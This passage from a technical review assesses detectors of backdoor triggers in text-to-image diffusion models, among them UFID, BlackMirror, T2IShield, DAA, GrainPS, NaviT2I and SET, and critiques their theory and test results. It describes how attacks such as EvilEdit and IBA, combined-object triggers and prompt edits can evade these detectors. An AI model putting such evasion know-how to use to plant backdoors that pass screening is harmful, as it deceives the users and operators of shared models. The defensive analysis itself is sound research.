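Four pictures form six pairs. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the sum is 5.4 and the density is $5.4/12=0.45$. If every pair has a similarity of 0.6, the density is $3.6/12=0.30$. With a threshold of 0.4, UFID would block the prompt that scored 0.45 and accept the one that scored 0.30.

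The formula adds up each pair once but divides by twice the number of pairs, so the density is half the average similarity and cannot exceed 0.5. This doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it does affect the comparison with the threshold. UFID sets the threshold by rendering 20 clean prompts, averaging each image's similarity to the other 19, and taking the highest of these averages. The halved score is therefore compared with a threshold that hasn't been halved. Scores and thresholds in later tests of UFID are well above 0.5, so those tests evidently use the plain average.

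A more serious weakness of the threshold rule is that its 20 pictures come from 20 unrelated prompts, while the score compares variations of one prompt. Four clean pictures of a dog under an umbrella have a lot in common, even if one also contains a dishwasher, so their score could easily exceed a threshold set from unrelated scenes.

### The causal argument for UFID

Guan and colleagues justify the method with a causal diagram. In a clean model, the input and the picture are connected only because the input causes the picture. In a backdoored model, the attack is also a confounder, or common cause, of the two, because it puts the trigger into the input and links the trigger to the target. They argue that this creates a second route from input to picture, which overwhelms the ordinary one. Appending "Iron Man" to a clean prompt should therefore change the picture a lot, but appending it to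 a triggered prompt leaves the trigger in place, so the target should still appear.

They support the argument with a theorem about starting noise. Let $\sigma_c$ be the variance of the pictures made from clean inputs and $\sigma_b$ the variance of those made from triggered inputs. The perturbation raises the variance of the starting noise from 1 to $\rho^2$. The theorem assumes that both sets of pictures follow Gaussian distributions, and that $\sigma_c\ge\sigma_b+\rho^2$. According to a lemma, the perturbation divides both variances by $\rho^2$, so the new variances satisfy

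$$\sigma_c'-\sigma_b'=\frac{\sigma_c-\sigma_b}{\rho^2}\ge 1$$

It follows that two clean pictures are, on average, further apart than two backdoored ones.

The theorem assumes that backdoored pictures vary less than clean ones, which is what a defender needs to show. It also gives no reason to perturb the input. If $\sigma_c=5$, $\sigma_b=1$ and $\rho^2=2$, perturbing the input shrinks the gap between the variances from 4 to 2, so under the theorem's assumptions the defender would see a larger difference by rendering the unperturbed input several times.

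The Gaussian assumption is also unrealistic for a text-to-image model, because it would make all the pictures variations on one average picture. A real model can draw the dog on the left or the right, indoors or outdoors. The proof sets $\rho^2=2$, which corresponds to adding noise as strong as the original, but the detector's weight of 0.01 raises the variance by only about 0.01%. The theorem also does not cover appended phrases, which UFID uses on text-to-image models.

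Whether backdoored pictures really are more alike is therefore a question for experiments. Li and colleagues, who designed BlackMirror, measured the average similarity within UFID's groups of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack and target | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 0.799 | 0.806 |
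| BadT2I, dog replaced with cat | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.748 | 0.764 |

The assumption holds when the target replaces the whole picture, and similarity then rises by about 0.13. When the target is an object, a patch or a style, similarity rises by less than 0.02, because the rest of the picture still varies with the prompt. The averages for clean prompts differ between attacks by more than this smaller rise. A threshold of 0.81 would flag the average clean prompt in the VillanDiffusion test and miss the average triggered prompt in all three BadT2I tests.

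### How well UFID works on each attack

UFID performed best on small generators that take no prompt, where Guan and colleagues report AUCs of 96% to 100% against BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with captions of celebrity faces and Pokémon pictures as prompts, the AUC ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the attack.

The lowest figures are for a personalization attack. On the celebrity captions, UFID caught 72% of the triggered prompts, and 76% of the prompts it flagged contained the trigger. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, as the set-up suggests, UFID wrongly flagged about 23% of the clean ones.

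These results depend on the image encoder. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the AUC against VillanDiffusion fell from 94% to 64% on the Pokémon prompts. CLIP learned from a much wider range of pictures and captions, which probably helps it recognize that two drawings show the same thing.

Two other groups later tested UFID on newer attacks. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used 15 variations per prompt and a threshold of 0.776, calculated from 3,000 clean prompts. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. The table compares the AUCs.

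| Attack | Guan and colleagues, SD 1.4 | *Dynamic Attention Analysis*, SD 1.4 | Li, Liu and colleagues, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 94–96% | 99% | – |
| Rickrolling | 87–91% | 98% | 62% |
| Personalization | 81–82% | – | – |
| BadT2I | – | 70% | 71% |
| EvilEdit | – | 53% | 62% |
| MasqLoRA (an attack delivered as an adapter) | – | – | 68% |

UFID still detects VillanDiffusion very well, where the target is a fixed image, but performs close to chance against EvilEdit, which replaces one object. The results for Rickrolling differ widely, probably in part because Rickrolling can either replace the whole prompt or add a single attribute, and UFID detects the first version much more easily. The 2025 test also excluded triggered prompts that had failed to produce the target, which makes detection easier.

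UFID's AUC against Rickrolling was only 40% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model with a different type of denoiser. The clean pictures were therefore usually more alike than the triggered ones, whereas UFID relies on the triggered ones being more alike. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested detectors that read the model's internal values, which reached AUCs of 74% to 99% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

In the 2025 test, UFID had an AUC of 66% against an attack called IBA, but at the threshold of 0.776 it detected essentially no triggered prompts.

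Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID is limited when the attacker's pictures are as varied as clean ones. They found that its scores for clean and triggered prompts were hard to tell apart when BadT2I replaced motorbikes with bicycles. They also tested an attack whose target was a fixed picture of Mickey Mouse, with some clean images mixed in to make the pictures more varied. This weakened UFID, but the model also stopped producing the target reliably. An attacker who replaces motorbikes with bicycles gets varied pictures without making the backdoor less reliable.

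### Comparing each picture with its prompt

Guan and colleagues added a second score to UFID, which uses CLIP's text and image encoders to measure how well a picture fits its prompt. Pictures of bicycles fit a prompt for a motorbike poorly, however much the bicycles vary. The combined score rises when the pictures resemble one another and when the picture fits the prompt poorly. With 100 prompts for each type of target, it reached AUCs of 94% for objects, 90% for patches and 86% for styles.

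Li and colleagues tested the second score alone, as a simple baseline for BlackMirror. The baseline flags a prompt if the cosine similarity between the prompt and its picture is too low, so it needs only one picture. The similarity fell from 0.292 to 0.198 under VillanDiffusion and from 0.316 to 0.213 under a personalization attack. It hardly changed under BadT2I, falling from 0.321 to 0.305 when the attack replaced a dog with a cat, and it was 0.320 when the attack added a patch.

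CLIP similarity can miss a backdoor's effect because CLIP condenses the whole scene into one vector. If the user asks for a dog asleep on a bed by the window and the backdoor turns the dog into a cat, the bed and the window still match the request. A backdoor that adds a patch in the corner leaves everything the user asked for in the image.

UFID's 90% against patches is surprising given these measurements, because neither of the two scores it combines changes much when BadT2I adds a patch. The two groups used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

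### BlackMirror: looking for one wrong detail

BlackMirror compares the prompt with the picture object by object. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog under an umbrella and contains an invisible trigger. The backdoored model draws a cat under an umbrella, and a tree happens to appear in the background.

In the first stage, a language model lists the objects in the prompt, in this case a dog and an umbrella. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists, here a cat, an umbrella and a tree. The language model then decides which objects match, allowing for synonyms. BlackMirror treats the umbrella as safe because it appears in both the prompt and the picture. It treats the cat and the tree as suspicious because they appear only in the picture, and the dog because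 it appears only in the prompt.

Most suspicious objects are harmless, since almost any picture contains things that the prompt did not mention. The second stage therefore checks whether they persist. BlackMirror randomly removes safe objects from the prompt, in this case the umbrella, and renders five new pictures. The dog and the trigger stay in the prompt. For each picture, it asks the vision-language model whether the picture contains a cat, and converts the model's internal scores for the answers "yes" and "no", $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$, into a probability:

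$$s_i(o)=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

The stability score of an object $o$ is the average over the $N=5$ pictures. For a new object it measures how reliably the object is present, and for a lost object how reliably it is absent:

$$s_{\text{new}}(o)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i(o),\qquad s_{\text{lost}}(o)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-s_i(o)\big)$$

BlackMirror flags the prompt if the highest score among the suspicious objects exceeds 0.999. Suppose the probabilities for the cat are 0.9998, 0.9995, 0.9999, 0.9996 and 0.9997. The cat's score is their average, 0.9997, so BlackMirror flags the prompt. If the tree appears in only one of the five pictures, its score is about 0.2.

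BlackMirror also runs parallel checks for patches and styles on the same pictures. It uses the vision-language model to check whether any region looks pasted in, and whether the picture has a particular style that the prompt did not request. For both checks, "yes" only has to be more probable than "no", rather than meet the 0.999 threshold.

The threshold for objects is so strict that BlackMirror can miss a backdoor that works only some of the time. If the cat is missing from one of the five pictures, its score cannot exceed about 0.8. At the 61% success rate that Lin and colleagues measured for EvilEdit, five independent renderings would all show the target only about 8% of the time ($0.61^5$). BlackMirror still caught 86% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts, partly because Li and colleagues counted a triggered prompt as backdoored only if its first picture showed the target. Prompts that work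 once may also be more likely to work again.

### Results for BlackMirror

Without the second stage, BlackMirror wrongly flagged an average of 93% of clean prompts across eight tests, including every clean prompt in seven of them. With it, the average fell to 15%. Much of the improvement comes from the first new picture. In the BadT2I test on dogs and cats, the false positive rate was 25% with one new picture and 14% with five. Against VillanDiffusion, the four extra pictures helped more, reducing the rate from 56% to 28%.

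Li and colleagues compared BlackMirror with UFID and the CLIP baseline on the same eight tests, then on eight more with different targets. The table gives averages.

| | UFID | CLIP similarity | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, main tests | 80% | 72% | 95% |
| False positive rate, main tests | 49% | 43% | 15% |
| True positive rate, further targets | 66% | 66% | 90% |
| False positive rate, further targets | 59% | 21% | 11% |

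UFID's false positive rate of 49% is partly due to a poorly chosen threshold. When Rickrolling replaced the whole prompt, UFID caught every triggered prompt but also flagged 60% of the clean ones, even though average similarity was 0.93 for triggered prompts and 0.80 for clean ones. A higher threshold would have avoided many of these false positives, but changing the threshold would not have helped much with BadT2I, where the two averages were almost the same.

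UFID did better than BlackMirror on VillanDiffusion in the main tests. It flagged no clean prompts, while BlackMirror flagged 28%. If the target is always the same picture, comparing whole pictures is the more direct test.

BlackMirror achieved an F1 score of 89%, compared with 66% for the CLIP baseline. F1 accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms. When Li and colleagues used BlackMirror's vision-language model directly as a detector, it scored 69%, so BlackMirror's advantage does not come simply from using that model.

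The matching step may explain BlackMirror's worst result on the further targets. BlackMirror caught only 52% of the triggered prompts when BadT2I replaced motorbikes with bicycles, compared with 90% when it replaced dogs with cats. The language model has instructions to treat two objects as a match if they are synonyms or if one is a typical example of the other. It may well match "bike" with "motorbike", in which case the replacement never reaches the second stage.

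The remaining false alarms occur because some details that a clean model adds are as stable as a backdoor's. Li and colleagues assume that these details change with the prompt. But a model asked for a chef chopping onions will probably draw a knife every time, even after BlackMirror removes the onions from the prompt. Because the knife persists and wasn't in the prompt, it looks like a backdoor target. A clean character adapter could cause similar false alarms, since its purpose is to draw the same person every time.

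All these figures come from small tests. Li and colleagues say they generated 200 prompts for each combination of original and target, half of them with the trigger, but their percentages fit a total of about 50. For EvilEdit, the true positive rate of 85.71% equals 18 out of 21, and the false positive rate of 10.34% equals 3 out of 29. With 3 false alarms in 29 prompts, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

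The labels add to the uncertainty because Li and colleagues treated a triggered prompt as clean if its first picture did not show the target. If the backdoor then worked in the five new pictures, BlackMirror's correct detection of the trigger would count as a false alarm.

The paper's results are also inconsistent in places. Li and colleagues write that BlackMirror keeps false positives below 5% against attacks that replace objects, but their table shows 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit. The false positive rates for the two style attacks, 20% and 28%, are swapped between two tables. In the BadT2I test, the true positive rate rises from 84% to 90% when the threshold tightens from 0.99 to 0.999. A stricter threshold can't catch more triggers in the same prompts, so these figures must come from different runs or different labels.

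The results of that test depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.9999, BlackMirror caught only 50% of the triggered prompts, with no reduction in false alarms. Li and colleagues chose 0.999 because it gave the best balance on the attacks they were testing. Results on further targets suggest that this threshold works beyond those cases, but those tests used the same attack methods and base model.

### When editing the prompt disables the trigger

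UFID and BlackMirror both change the prompt and rely on the trigger surviving, which it does not always do. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* that small edits can stop a backdoor from activating, and proposed making such edits to every prompt as a defence. Their method replaces look-alike foreign characters with ordinary Latin ones, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and randomly inserts or deletes letters. For example, when a backdoor makes "beautiful car" produce a Chow Chow, the misspelling "beautful car" produces a car again.

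On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edits reduced the success rate of Rickrolling and a Textual Inversion attack from 100% to 0%, but VillanDiffusion still succeeded in 28% to 30% of cases. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Chew and colleagues adjusted the type and strength of the edits to each attack, while a real defender doesn't know which attack to prepare for.

They explain the result using the text encoder's vectors. Before the attack, the vector for "beautiful car" is close to the one for "beautiful automobile". The attack moves the trigger's vector towards "chow chow" but doesn't move the vectors that were near it, so a synonym doesn't activate the backdoor.

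The same group later found that this is not true of every attack. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "mb pen". Swapping words for synonyms left its success rate at 100%. The 2024 edits reduced it to 63% or 32%, depending on which model judged the images, but made the images much worse, partly because changing letters can turn a "pen" into a "pan". The synonym test may be a little unfair, since "mb" has no obvious synonym. But in another example, "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for "cat") still activated a backdoor planted under "beautiful cat".

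The difference makes sense because EvilEdit does not change the text encoder, so a synonym's vector stays close to the trigger's. The altered matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply both vectors, so the resulting keys and values are also similar.

Chew and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the trigger with a phrase that means something different but produces a similar image, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". A language model also lengthens the prompt with small details. In tests with long prompts, this reduced the success rate of most attacks to nearly 0%. The exception was a VillanDiffusion backdoor triggered by "latte coffee", which still succeeded 73% to 81% of the time.

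These defences try to stop the backdoor without detecting it, but their results also show a problem for detectors. If a probe's edit disables the trigger, the new pictures look normal and the probe classifies the prompt as clean. One failure among several variations can be enough to cause this mistake. Suppose UFID makes four pictures of the target, and each pair has a similarity of 0.95. If the trigger fails in one variation, and that picture has a similarity of only 0.6 to the other three, the average drops to $(3\times0.95+3\times0.6)/6\approx0.78$, which is within the range of Li and colleagues' averages for clean prompts.

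UFID avoids the most obvious danger, altering the trigger, by only adding words to the prompt. This seems to work even for triggers meant to come last, since UFID still detected VillanDiffusion's trigger word, which normally ends the prompt, with another phrase after it. But longer prompts can weaken a trigger. Chew and colleagues found in 2025 that most attacks worked nearly 100% of the time in short prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger. In long, detailed captions, most of them became much less reliable, and EvilEdit's success rate fell to 0%. An appended phrase is much shorter than a full caption, so it probably weakens the trigger less, but any weakening makes detection harder.

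BlackMirror shortens the prompt, which should help if long prompts weaken triggers, but it may also delete the trigger. It assumes that an object drawn correctly has nothing to do with the backdoor. An attacker could make the trigger a combination of ordinary objects, so that the model draws a cat instead of a dog only when the prompt also mentions an umbrella. The model would draw the umbrella as requested, BlackMirror would remove it from the prompt as safe, and the model would then draw the dog correctly.

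Making the edits as small as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because clean images also stay alike when the prompt hardly changes, so the test can't distinguish them from backdoored ones. How much the prompt can change without disabling the trigger depends on the attack, which the operator doesn't know.

### The trigger must already be in the prompt

UFID, the CLIP baseline and BlackMirror have nothing to detect unless the prompt already contains the trigger. They can't supply a trigger, however well they preserve an existing one. This requirement is easy to miss in the tests because researchers put the trigger into about half of the prompts.

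UFID could in principle add the trigger by accident, if one of its random phrases contained it. One picture would then show the target while the others looked normal, so the pictures would be less alike and the score would fall, making detection less likely. BlackMirror only removes words from the prompt, so it can't introduce a trigger.

This is acceptable for a service operator, but a sharing site needs another way to find the words that activate a backdoor in an uploaded model.

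## Reading the model's internal response to a prompt

An operator with the model's weights can check a prompt without comparing finished pictures. Each pass through the denoiser produces attention maps, activations and a noise prediction, and a trigger may disturb these even when the picture looks plausible. Six detectors published between 2024 and 2026 check for these disturbances. Like UFID and BlackMirror, they test one prompt at a time.

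### Attention maps that look alike

In a clean model, the attention maps of "dog" and "umbrella" are each strongest where that object appears in the image. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger can make the maps of all the other words resemble its own, which they call assimilation. This effect makes sense if the attacker wants the same picture whatever the prompt, because the trigger then has to override every other word.

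T2IShield tests for assimilation in two ways. Both begin by averaging each token's map over the 50 denoising steps, which gives one map $M_i$ for each of the $L$ tokens. The first test measures how far these maps are from their own average, $\bar M$:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i-\bar M\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, two words and a picture with only four locations might give the maps $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$. Their average is $(0.5,0,0,0.5)$, and each map is 0.71 away from it, so $F=0.71$. If a trigger gives both words the same map, $F=0$. On real maps, T2IShield flags a prompt when $F$ is below 2.5.

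The second test keeps more of the detail. It reduces each map to 20 numbers and computes their covariance matrix $C$, which records how these numbers vary together from token to token. The matrix has the same size for short and long prompts. From its eigenvalues $\Lambda$ and eigenvectors $U$, T2IShield computes the matrix logarithm,

$$\log C=U\,\log(\Lambda)\,U^\top$$

which makes it reasonable to compare covariance matrices entry by entry. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the weighted sum of entries that best separates clean prompts from backdoored ones.

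Both tests need labelled examples of backdoored prompts. Wang and colleagues used 3,000 of them, along with 3,000 clean prompts, to choose the threshold and train the classifier. The final test used prompts with different triggers and targets, but from the same two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. The results therefore show how well T2IShield handles new triggers, but give little evidence of how well it would handle a new kind of attack.

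The distance test reached an F1 score of 95% on Rickrolling and 78% on VillanDiffusion, and the covariance test reached 91% and 87%. On VillanDiffusion, only 66% of the prompts that the distance test flagged contained a trigger. If half of the VillanDiffusion prompts were clean, as in the test set overall, the distance test wrongly flagged about 49% of the clean ones and the covariance test about 23%.

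T2IShield can also look for the trigger inside a flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from each half and keeps the half whose picture resembles the one from the full prompt. It repeats this until one token remains. If neither half gives a similar picture, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. The search achieved an F1 score of 86%, but it requires a trigger that can produce the whole picture by itself.

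### Attacks that leave most of the prompt alone

Assimilation is a much weaker signal when the attacker changes only one object. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues) gives an example in which an EvilEdit trigger turns a cat walking among people into a zebra. The people stay in the picture, and the words that describe them keep their own attention maps. In the paper's tests, T2IShield's F1 score was 88% on Rickrolling and 74% on VillanDiffusion, but only 36% on EvilEdit and 20% on a personalization attack. Its search for the trigger scored 0% on EvilEdit, probably because half of the prompt doesn't describe the same scene as the whole.

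The attack IBA weakens the signal in another way, by using a sentence structure as its trigger. A prompt can activate the backdoor through its word order without containing any unusual word, so no single token has to take over the other tokens' attention maps. IBA also adds a training penalty to reduce the statistical traces that earlier detectors relied on.

A detector can also fail because its threshold is wrong for a new attack. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* re-tested T2IShield's distance test on IBA and found an AUC of 94%, but an F1 score below 1% at the threshold of 2.5. The maps of triggered prompts were still more alike than those of clean prompts, but hardly any scored below 2.5. A threshold set from clean prompts alone, such as the score that 5% of them fall below, would probably have caught many more. It would not have helped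 much with EvilEdit, where the AUC was only 57%.

### How attention changes from step to step

The same group's newer detector measures how quickly the maps change instead of how similar they are. It focuses on the end token, which CLIP's tokenizer places after the last word and whose vector summarizes the whole prompt. When the model renders a clean prompt, the end token's map usually changes faster than the other maps in the early steps, as attention moves from the summary to individual words. With a triggered prompt, it usually changes more slowly. The group suggests that the model has learned a fixed pattern for the trigger, so attention spreads less readily to the other words.

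The simpler version, DAA-I, measures the change in each token's map between one denoising step $j$ and the next. It then subtracts the average change of the other tokens from that of the end token, $e$:

$$\Delta_i^{j}=\lVert M_i^{j+1}-M_i^{j}\rVert_F,\qquad s=\sum_{j}\Big[\Delta_e^{j}-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\neq e}\Delta_i^{j}\Big]$$

The sum covers a few steps near the start. DAA-I flags the prompt if $s$ is at most 0.00048. Most clean prompts score above zero and most triggered ones below it.

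The second version, DAA-S, also takes into account how the tokens' maps are related. It gives each token a number $x_i$ that changes over time according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\gamma_i x_i+c\sum_{k\neq i}w_{ik}\,(x_k-x_i)$$

The weight $w_{ik}$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger when the maps of tokens $i$ and $k$ are more similar, so the numbers for tokens with similar maps move closer together. The coefficient $\gamma_i$ is $-10$ for the end token and $-1$ for the others, and $c$ is 1. DAA-S then computes the same score as before, using the changes in $x_i$ in place of $\Delta_i^j$.

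*Dynamic Attention Analysis* proves that this system always converges. The proof holds for any set of attention maps, because every $\gamma_i$ is negative and the other term only brings the values closer together. So the proof gives no reason to expect triggered prompts to score lower than clean ones.

The evaluation of DAA-S used six backdoors planted by each of five attacks, four for choosing the steps and thresholds and two for testing. The clean prompts were the backdoored prompts with the triggers removed, so both groups described the same scenes, which makes the comparison fairer than one with unrelated clean prompts. DAA-S reached an AUC of nearly 100% on Rickrolling, 99% on VillanDiffusion and 98% on IBA, but only 80% on EvilEdit and 61% on BadT2I.

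At its chosen threshold, DAA-S did worse on the newer attacks. Its F1 score was 99% on Rickrolling but 67% on IBA and 60% on BadT2I. In a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of 67%.

The choice of steps also strongly affects the F1 score. For one starting step, extending the DAA-S window from five steps to six reduced the score on the training prompts from 79% to 0.1%.

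The group also tried to evade its own detector with a version of EvilEdit that leaves the end token out of the edit. The AUC of DAA-S fell only from 86% to 83%, while the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%. This suggests that EvilEdit relies partly on the end token.

### Words that change an object's meaning

Xu and colleagues designed their detector, GrainPS, for triggers that may affect only one object. It examines only the keys and values in the cross-attention layers, so it does not run the denoising process.

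In a clean model, the keys and values for "beautiful cat" are similar to those for "cat", because a beautiful cat is still a cat. If "beautiful cat" is a trigger that makes the model generate a zebra, the two sets are much less similar. GrainPS looks for words that change an object in this way.

It first uses a grammar tagger to find the object words in the prompt, then pairs every word $w$ with every object word $o$. A ten-word prompt with two objects gives 20 pairs. For each pair, GrainPS compares the two-word phrase $wo$ with the object word alone, using the key and value matrices $W_\ell$ of all $n$ cross-attention layers:

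$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{model}}(w,o)=\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\cos\big(W_\ell\,C(wo),\;W_\ell\,C(o)\big)$$

Harmless words can also change an object's meaning. A motorcycle store, for instance, looks different from most other stores. GrainPS therefore compares the same two phrases with BERT, a separate language model that the attacker has not touched, and subtracts BERT's similarity:

$$a(w,o)=\mathrm{sim}_{\text{model}}(w,o)-\mathrm{sim}_{\text{BERT}}(w,o)$$

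Suppose the suspect model gives "motorcycle store" and "store" a similarity of 0.6, and BERT gives them 0.7. The score is $-0.1$, so the two models roughly agree. If the suspect model gives "beautiful cat" and "cat" a similarity of 0.4 and BERT gives them 0.9, the score is $-0.5$. GrainPS treats a pair as suspicious if its score is below $-0.29$.

The threshold is the average of the lowest 5% of scores from clean prompts run through an ordinary pretrained model. The number of prompts hardly affects the threshold, which changed by less than 0.02 when Xu and colleagues varied that number from 10 to 10,000.

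GrainPS then counts the suspicious pairs that contain each word, counting a pair twice if its two words are adjacent in the prompt. The stated rule flags the prompt if any word's count exceeds 2, but presumably means "at least 2", because the trigger in "a beautiful cat" can reach only 2 when the prompt contains one object. The word with the high count is the suspected trigger, so GrainPS doesn't need a separate search to find it.

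Xu and colleagues trained six backdoored models for each of four attacks and tested GrainPS on each model with 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. The F1 score for detecting triggered prompts was 97% on Rickrolling, 93% on VillanDiffusion, 88% on the personalization attack and 87% on EvilEdit. The F1 score for locating the trigger was between 84% and 97%. GrainPS detected 91% of the EvilEdit prompts but also flagged about 17% of the clean ones. On EvilEdit, the F1 score fell by 4 points without the BERT correction and by 10 points when a single suspicious pair was enough to flag a prompt.

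These tests did not include BadT2I or IBA, and GrainPS may be poorly suited to both. BadT2I's corner patch does not have to change what the model draws for "cat". Splitting a sentence into pairs of words destroys its structure, so a trigger like IBA's would probably disappear before GrainPS could test it.

### Masking one word at a time

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, by Zhai, Li and colleagues, introduces a detector called NaviT2I (first named NaviDet). It masks one word of the prompt at a time, leaving the rest in place, and measures how much the denoiser's activations change. Masking a trigger should cause an unusually large change, because without the trigger the model goes back to drawing what the prompt describes.

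For each word except very common ones such as "a" and "with", NaviT2I replaces the word's token with a padding token. Let $y$ be the original prompt and $y_k$ the version with word $k$ masked. NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step on each version, from the same starting noise, and compares the activations $H_\ell$ in every layer $\ell$:

$$\delta(y,y_k)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{m_\ell}\big\lVert H_\ell(y)-H_\ell(y_k)\big\rVert_1,\qquad V_k=\frac{\delta(y,y_k)}{\lVert C(y)-C(y_k)\rVert_2}$$

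Here $m_\ell$ is the number of activations in the layer, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. In convolutional layers, NaviT2I first averages the activations over the picture. The denominator of $V_k$ measures how much the masking changed the text encoder's output. Without it, words that matter a lot to the prompt's meaning would look suspicious.

The final score compares the largest $V_k$ with typical values in the same prompt:

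$$S=\frac{\max_k V_k}{\text{mean of the } V_k \text{ below the 75th percentile}}$$

Suppose six words have values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0. The 75th percentile is about 1.18, so the denominator is the average of the first four values, 0.95, and the score is $5.0/0.95\approx5.3$. If the last value were 1.3, the score would be about 1.4.

NaviT2I needs no backdoored examples. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of clean prompts' scores and flags any prompt that scores above $\mu+1.2\sigma$. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, this threshold wrongly flags about 11.5% of clean prompts.

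Zhai and colleagues give two reasons for looking only at the first step. One is a theorem that, for an ideally trained denoiser, the effect of changing the prompt shrinks exponentially as the noise decreases. The other is an experiment in which they switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation. The finished image followed the prompt used in the early steps, even when the other prompt was used for more of the steps. These results suggest that a prompt has most of its influence early on, but they don't show that every backdoor affects the activations in the first step.

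On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I averaged an AUC of 96% over eight versions of five attacks. It did worst on EvilEdit, with an AUC of 85.5% and an accuracy of 72%. It also worked on triggers made of several tokens, because masking any one token usually disables the trigger. Attackers usually require all the tokens to be present so that the backdoor does not activate by accident. Against a BadT2I trigger made of a whole sentence, the AUC was lower, at 90%.

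Zhai and colleagues also tried to evade NaviT2I by using a writing style as the trigger instead of particular words. The attack succeeded on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and also activated on 16% of clean ones. They suggested that the denoiser may be bad at learning such triggers.

### Rescaling the attention weights

IBA avoids that difficulty by planting its trigger in the text encoder. Masking one word leaves most of the sentence's structure intact, so it may not cause an unusual change in activations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of only 55% for NaviT2I against IBA in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. Their detector, SET, alters how strongly the prompt's tokens compete for attention without changing the prompt itself.

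SET multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R_\lambda=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,Q^\top K}{\sqrt d}\right)V^\top,\qquad D(\lambda)=\mathrm{MSE}(R_\lambda,\,R_1)$$

At $\lambda=1$, the layer works normally. A smaller factor spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a larger one concentrates it on the strongest token. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 at some location, and values of 1 and 0. The output is 0.88 at $\lambda=1$, 0.60 at $\lambda=0.2$, and almost exactly 1 at $\lambda=7$. $D(\lambda)$ is the mean squared difference between the rescaled output and the normal one.

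SET measures $D$ for factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, in selected layers and over the first five denoising steps. It also applies these factors to self-attention, through which parts of the image influence one another, but measures $D$ only in cross-attention. The resulting list of numbers describes how rescaling changes the model's internal response to the prompt.

A small neural network converts this list to a point $z$. SET trains the network on 1,000 clean prompts so that most of their points lie inside a small sphere with a fixed centre $q$. If the sphere has radius $R$, each point outside it incurs a penalty $e_i$, and training adjusts both the network and the radius to make the loss as small as possible:

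$$e_i=\max\!\big(0,\;\lVert z_i-q\rVert_2^2-R^2\big),\qquad \text{loss}=R^2+\frac{\bar e}{\nu}$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average penalty over the clean prompts, and $\nu$ controls how many of them may lie outside. SET flags a new prompt if $\lVert z-q\rVert_2^2>R^2$. It needs no backdoored examples. It also makes no assumption about whether a trigger makes the response larger or smaller, which is useful because the direction depends on the attack.

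The theory behind SET only weakly supports the method. Li, Li and colleagues prove that when the scaling factor $\lambda$ is close to 1, the average response is approximately $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, where $\Gamma$ measures sensitivity to rescaling. Clean and triggered prompts therefore have different average responses if their values of $\Gamma$ differ, but the theorem assumes this difference instead of proving it. The result also applies only near $\lambda=1$, while SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20. The researchers acknowledge both limits.

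SET had the best average AUC in their tests, at 95%, compared with 86% for DAA-S and 85% for NaviT2I. On IBA it reached 93%. SET learns the radius of its boundary from clean prompts, which removes the need to choose a threshold by hand, but its accuracy with that boundary was only 65% on both IBA and EvilEdit, in tests where guessing gives 50%.

A bigger concern is how much SET depends on its settings. The table shows the average AUC after changing only the number of clean training prompts or the number of denoising steps.

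| Clean prompts | AUC | Denoising steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 38% | 1 | 14% |
| 800 | 62% | 3 | 42% |
| **1,000** | **95%** | **5** | **95%** |
| 1,200 | 45% | 7 | 68% |
| 1,500 | 70% | 9 | 31% |

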